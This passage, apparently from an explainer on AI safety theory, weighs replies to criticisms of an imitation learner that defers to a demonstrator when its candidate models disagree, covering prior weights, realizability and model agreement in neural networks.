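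A second reply is that real systems run for a limited time. The model that is best at the end can't have had a vanishingly small weight earlier, because it would not have had time to recover, so a small enough α would have kept it throughout. But α may have to be extremely small. In the fair coin example, typical odds reached about 10⁶⁰ to one after 10,000 tosses. With the demonstrator who turns left half the time, an imitator with α = 10⁻⁶⁰ would ask about 10,000 questions on average before it dropped either model.

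Defenders also argue that an intelligent system would not keep the same models forever. If it had one model that predicts well for children and another that predicts well for the elderly, it could combine them. This would probably help in practice, but the theorems assume a fixed class with fixed prior weights, so they don't cover a learner that invents new models when its old ones fail.

Even with a suitable model class, it isn't clear how to check for agreement in large neural networks. Training usually produces one network, so comparing 100 models could take 100 times as much computation. Repeated training runs may also produce networks that make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Defenders see extracting a sufficiently varied set of models from one network as a well-defined research problem. Critics doubt that the approach will be productive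 and prefer theories that don't assume realizability, such as logical induction. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, but so far it needs an impractical amount of computation.
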